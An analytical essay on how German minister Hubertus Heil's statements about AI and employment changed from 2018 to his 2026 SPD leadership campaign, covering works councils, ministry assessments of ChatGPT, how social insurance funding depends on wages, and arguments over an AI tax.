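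At the insurer Ergo, ver.di negotiated a collective agreement on digital change, and the works council agreed on a procedure for introducing AI. Müller reported in November 2023 that a department using two programs to process care insurance claims had not shrunk, and that managers had promised not to cut jobs. This is encouraging, but the example covers only one department, and managers might have kept the staff anyway.

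In survey results cited by the OECD review, employers who consult their staff are more likely to report that AI has improved productivity and working conditions. This may simply be because well-run firms are more likely to consult, and the answers come from employers rather than workers. The results also don't show whether these firms kept more of their staff.

Employers argue that too much regulation is the greater danger. Rainer Dulger, president of the employers' association BDA, said in June 2026 that Germany has "a productivity problem" without AI, not an employment problem because of it, and that it too often starts by discussing regulation. If a company loses customers because of a long dispute over software, *d* falls and it may cut jobs. But it would have to lose a lot of business from a few months' delay before those job losses exceeded the ones a fast introduction can cause, and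 Dulger gave no figures for this.

When a company plans large job cuts, the works council can usually force it to pay compensation under a "social plan". This makes cuts more expensive and may reduce them, but the company still decides whether to use AI to expand or to operate with fewer people. The Bundesrat (2025), the chamber of the German states, called the 2021 reform a beginning and said the law no longer gave works councils an adequate say in major decisions about a company's future.

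## Did Heil's tone change after ChatGPT?

Heil's tone did not change much. Years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he was predicting massive change and saying that Germany would not run out of work. After the release, he extended the prediction from many jobs to every job and stopped giving a number for job losses. In 2026, as a candidate for the party leadership, he also spoke about how AI might help pay for the welfare state.

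### Before ChatGPT

Heil gave his fullest early account on 30 November 2018, exactly four years before ChatGPT came out. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Arbeit und Soziales, Hubertus Heil, zum Qualifizierungschancengesetz*, Heil (2018) told the Bundestag that digital change would rapidly transform the labour market over the next few years. He predicted that automation and technical progress would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs by 2025 while about 2.1 million new ones would appear, so Germany would still have enough work, though much of it would be different. The figures came from independent researchers who monitored the supply of skilled workers for his ministry.

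Heil blamed technology for the job losses, but said only that the new jobs would arise in the same period. Some of them might have appeared anyway. Researchers at the IAB and two other institutes tried to isolate the effect of technology by comparing a fully digitalised economy in 2025 with one in which technical progress continued as before. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2018), a foundation close to the unions, reported that they found 1.5 million jobs lost and 1.5 million gained. Heil's conclusion holds with either set of figures, but his surplus of 800,000 jobs sounds more favourable than no net gain.

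Such confidence was common in Germany. In a paper for a Berlin think tank, Lorenz called the German view of digitalisation surprisingly positive by international standards. Germans acknowledged that software might destroy jobs on a large scale, but assumed that as many would appear elsewhere.

Heil mentioned AI only once in the 2018 speech, as something car industry employees should learn to work with. His other examples were roofers who inspect a leak with a drone, plumbers who install modern hydraulics and designers who use 3D printers. He wanted the state to pay for training before people lost their jobs. Under the bill he was presenting, the Federal Employment Agency could cover the full cost of a course and up to 75 percent of wages at the smallest firms.

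He kept to this line in the following years. In April 2019, at a joint event with the metalworkers' union IG Metall, he launched a research project on the skills that digital change would require (BMAS, *Forschungsprojekt Kompetenz-Kompass gestartet*, 2019). He also said that AI policy should focus on "human beings and the benefits to society" (re:publica, *Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society*).

In an interview with the Financial Times in October 2020, which the BMAS (2020) republished, Heil said it was impossible to stop work from changing and that he did not want to. He was mainly defending a plan for a legal right to work from home. But he accepted that automation had been making some jobs obsolete since long before the pandemic, and he asked how higher productivity could benefit many people instead of a few. Two months later, in his foreword to the study for ver.di and IBM, he listed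 job loss among the common worries about AI. So he was already discussing job losses and the distribution of the gains before ChatGPT.

*Battle for future jobs*, an undated news report from one of Heil's summer tours, opens with the claim that robots are on the rise but that Heil does not want to leave Germany's jobs to them. It is most likely from July 2024, when his tour included AI and robotics projects at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, so it is poor evidence of how he talked before ChatGPT.

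### Spring 2023

Heil's ministry first had to give an official view of ChatGPT in March 2023, in reply to questions that the far-right AfD had written with ChatGPT's help. The ministry noted that it had not used ChatGPT for its answers. In its reply of 14 March, the Bundesregierung's *ChatGPT und die Zukunft der Arbeit* (2023), it said that the program's effects on the labour market were not yet foreseeable. Jobs might change, some might disappear, and new ones might arise. The ministry had no findings on people with medium or low qualifications. It expected ChatGPT to raise productivity, and cited an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with professionals who had degrees.

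The ministry evidently did not think ChatGPT required a new forecast. Asked about research, it pointed to a January 2019 scenario of a digitalised working world, whose assumptions about automation, it said, covered such programs. That now looks too relaxed, since Zika and colleagues expect AI to hit different workers from those threatened by earlier digitalisation.

Four weeks later the ministry answered questions from the conservative opposition in the Bundesregierung's *Auswirkungen von künstlicher Intelligenz auf den deutschen Arbeitsmarkt und Sozialstaat* (2023), dated 12 April. The ministry wrote that AI could change work in almost every occupational field, but it did not currently expect a significant effect on the unemployment rate. A "disruptive" rise in the use of AI might allow software to take over more tasks, but new jobs could offset this. The ministry was more worried about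 inequality between firms that used AI and those that did not, and between their employees. It also suggested that AI could do some of the work in occupations that no longer attracted enough people.

The April answer is more definite than the March one, but this does not show a change of mind within a month, because the questions differed. The AfD had asked about one program that was less than four months old. The conservatives had asked about AI in general, on which the ministry had years of research and about 25 staff working.

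The ministry's answer contrasts more sharply with what Heil himself said that April. The ministry wrote that AI *could* change work in *almost* every field, gave no date, and noted that only 11 percent of German companies actively used AI. Heil told Der Tagesspiegel that by 2035 no job would be unrelated to it. A minister can be bolder in an interview than in a written answer that speaks for the whole government, but nothing in the answer supports his date or his claim that there would be no exceptions.

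Others then made the claim even stronger. *How ChatGPT & Co. are changing the way we work*, by the consulting firm Lurse, reports Heil's view as "no company will be able to manage without AI by 2035", which goes well beyond a connection to AI. Comparing Heil's tone over time through such summaries makes it seem to have changed more than it did.

### From 2018 to 2023

Heil's statements from 2018 and 2023 don't suggest that ChatGPT persuaded him change would come sooner. In 2018 he looked seven years ahead, to 2025, and in 2023 he looked twelve years ahead, to 2035, though he made different claims about the two dates.

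Heil became bolder about whose work would change. In 2018 he gave examples from several trades, and in 2023 he included every job. The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed to this change of substance, though it may not have been the only cause, because the ministry's AI Observatory had been collecting signs of changing work since 2020. The new claim is weaker in one respect: it does not include numbers of jobs lost or gained, whereas his 2018 claim did.

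Heil became vaguer about job losses. In 2018 he told parliament that 1.3 million jobs would disappear, but in 2023 neither he nor his ministry offered a comparable figure for AI. This may have been honesty, since nobody had good data on such a new technology. But it made his message more comforting at a time when the technology had become more capable. He still concluded that work would not run out.

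Heil still saw training as the state's main task. The employee data law he announced in May 2023 added rules on what employers may do with AI, though he had already given works councils easier access to AI experts in 2021. But his emphasis shifted. In 2018 he had mostly described technology as something the state must prepare workers for. On his visit to Dortmund in July 2023 he also called it a contribution to "countering the shortage of skilled workers", according to TU Dortmund, and spoke of AI changing the work of "many employees", not of all. In Tübingen a year later he again stressed productivity and lighter workloads.

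Statements from Heil's last year in office are few, and most come from visits to research institutes, where a minister is unlikely to dwell on job losses, so they are weak evidence that he had grown more optimistic.

### The 2026 campaign

Heil said much less about AI and jobs after leaving the ministry, partly by choice. In *Gillamoos 2026*, a September 2026 speech at a Bavarian fair, Heil (2026) said that he had held back on the subjects he used to be responsible for, out of respect for those now doing the work. He made an exception for pensions.

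He mentioned AI in that speech mainly as a matter of power. He wanted Europe to build the AI of tomorrow itself, along with cars and semiconductors, and accused Donald Trump of trying to get rid of Europe's rules for AI and online platforms. Behind Trump he saw "tech oligarchs" who think no rules apply to them. He proposed a levy on the large American platforms to support non-profit local journalism. On people's fears for their jobs, he talked about car factories and China. He also complained that 2.6 million people between 20 and 30 had no vocational training while employers could not find staff, and he wanted every young person to have the chance of an apprenticeship by 2035. He did not ask whether AI might remove the entry-level jobs these young people need.

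He returned to AI and work in an interview published on 18 November by RedaktionsNetzwerk Deutschland (RND), a news service that supplies many regional papers. According to the agency report *Heil sieht KI als Möglichkeit zur Finanzierung der Sozialsysteme* in Unternehmen-Heute, he said that AI would upend the world of work. RND asked whether companies should pay social contributions on the labour that AI performs. Heil replied that if AI drives economic strength, it will also help to finance the state and social insurance. He added that AI needed clear rules so that it serves people, rather than people serving the algorithm or merely the profits of global technology companies.

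Heil had already predicted "massive" change in 2018, so "upend" is less alarmed than it sounds. The sentence about serving people closely follows what he said in Dortmund, but the mention of technology companies is new. His new role helps to explain this change of emphasis. As minister he needed companies to cooperate with his ministry and coalition partners to vote for his bills, whereas now he needs the votes of Social Democratic delegates. When he promoted his candidacy on the talk show *Caren Miosga* on 29 November, Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *„Habe da wirklich Lust drauf“* (2026) led with his wish to change the party rather than with AI.

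The remark about financing may be a substantive change. The law Heil presented in 2018 was part of a package that cut unemployment insurance contributions by half a percentage point, which the state could afford because employment was so high. He did not ask then what would happen to the contributions if machines did more of the work. An interviewer raised that question in 2026, and Heil's answer committed him to very little.

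### Why social insurance depends on wages

German employers and employees pay contributions for pensions, health care, long-term care and unemployment insurance. For most employees these are a percentage of the wage, up to a ceiling. Companies don't pay wages to software, so nobody pays contributions on the work it does.

A firm might need only five of its ten bookkeepers. If each earned 50,000 euros a year and contributions were 40 percent of wages, split equally between employer and employee, social insurance would lose 100,000 euros a year when five of them left. The firm would save 300,000 euros, with 250,000 in wages and 50,000 in employer's contributions. If it spent 100,000 of this on software, its profit would rise by 200,000. At a rate of about 30 percent, it would pay 60,000 euros more in tax, but this would go to general public budgets, not to social insurance. The software company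 might pay most of its own tax in another country. The contributions would return if the five bookkeepers found new jobs at the same pay; otherwise, social insurance would also have to support them.

For the whole economy, contributions are roughly

*c* × *λ* × *Y*,

where *Y* is total output, *λ* the share of it that goes to wages and *c* the contribution rate. AI can raise *Y* and lower *λ* at the same time. In the AI scenario of Zika and colleagues, output ends up 11.3 percent higher than it otherwise would. If wages started at 60 percent of output, contributions would still be at least as high as without AI unless the share fell below about 54 percent.

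Heil's answer to RND is therefore right if wages keep up reasonably well with output. If they don't, growth alone will not fund social insurance, and the state will have to raise the money another way. The Wirtschaftsrat, a business association, warns in *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit* that the economy could grow while the wage bill lagged behind, especially if the profits went to foreign providers. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider the extreme case, in which machines can do virtually all economically valuable work. Revenue from labour taxes might then shrink just when people needed redistribution most.

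Germany is some way from that case, and ageing is the more immediate strain on its pension system. But pension reforms are meant to last for decades. *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026), from the financial services company MLP, quotes a warning that a reform with no way to adjust is built on sand once the wage share shifts.

### The dispute over an AI tax

Heil, who is running to lead the SPD, could have meant that growth will raise more money through existing taxes, or that companies should pay a new levy on AI. Others in Berlin have been more specific about an AI tax. Wildberger, the digital minister from the conservative CDU, wants to tax the revenue that companies generate with AI. The SPD's parliamentary group planned in September 2026 to call for higher taxes on productivity gains from AI and on large technology companies, according to eco (2026),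 the German internet industry's association, which opposes the idea. *Ministerin Bas* reports that Bas also wanted to tax the profits.

A 2 percent tax on AI revenue would apply to what customers pay, before costs. A translation agency that used AI for everything and had a million euros in revenue and 50,000 in profit would owe 20,000 euros, or two fifths of its profit. It would owe the same on that revenue even if it made no profit. A tax on profits avoids this problem. A tax on productivity gains would be fairer in principle, but the tax office would have to know how productive the firm would have been without AI.

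Wildberger's tax also requires someone to decide which revenue AI has generated. If a bakery uses AI to plan how many rolls to bake, it is unclear whether the tax would apply to all of its sales or only to the rolls it would otherwise have thrown away. MLP reports critics' objection that AI applications are hard to separate and value for tax purposes, and concedes that it has merit.

Experts consulted by the broadcaster ntv raised broader objections, warning that an AI tax would miss the cause of the crisis in social insurance, threaten medium-sized firms and stifle Germany's competitiveness (Kipper, 2026, *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*). The first objection is strong for today's deficits, since AI has so far displaced few people in Germany, but weaker for the 2030s. The effect on competitiveness would depend heavily on the tax's design. A tax on AI services sold to German consumers,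 for example, would fall on foreign and domestic providers alike.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, agree that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. But they want governments to distinguish between AI as a final service, such as a private chatbot subscription, and AI as a productive investment, such as a machine builder's design software. Taxing the investment would discourage the growth that is supposed to provide the revenue. Wildberger's general tax on AI revenue would hit both. Value-added tax already makes much the same distinction, because businesses can normally reclaim it on what they buy, but it takes a larger share of income from poorer households because they spend more of what they earn.

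A study for eco estimates that AI-supported product innovations and new services in Germany generate more than 120 billion euros in turnover. A 1 percent tax on 120 billion would raise 1.2 billion euros a year. If AI eliminated 800,000 jobs at 50,000 euros each and no new ones appeared, social insurance would lose about 16 billion a year in contributions, again assuming a rate of 40 percent. Replacing that would take a tax of about 13 percent of turnover, which is higher than many firms' profit margins. This is a pessimistic case, because the IAB expects a similar number of new jobs, and AI turnover will probably grow. But a tax low enough for firms to tolerate would not replace the lost contributions then unless AI turnover grew many times over.

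Wildberger expects strong growth from AI, alongside the harder start for young people that he has warned of, according to heise online's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026). If he is right about both, output could rise faster than wages. In that case, Heil's expectation that AI will help pay for social insurance would depend on a tax Heil has not yet described.
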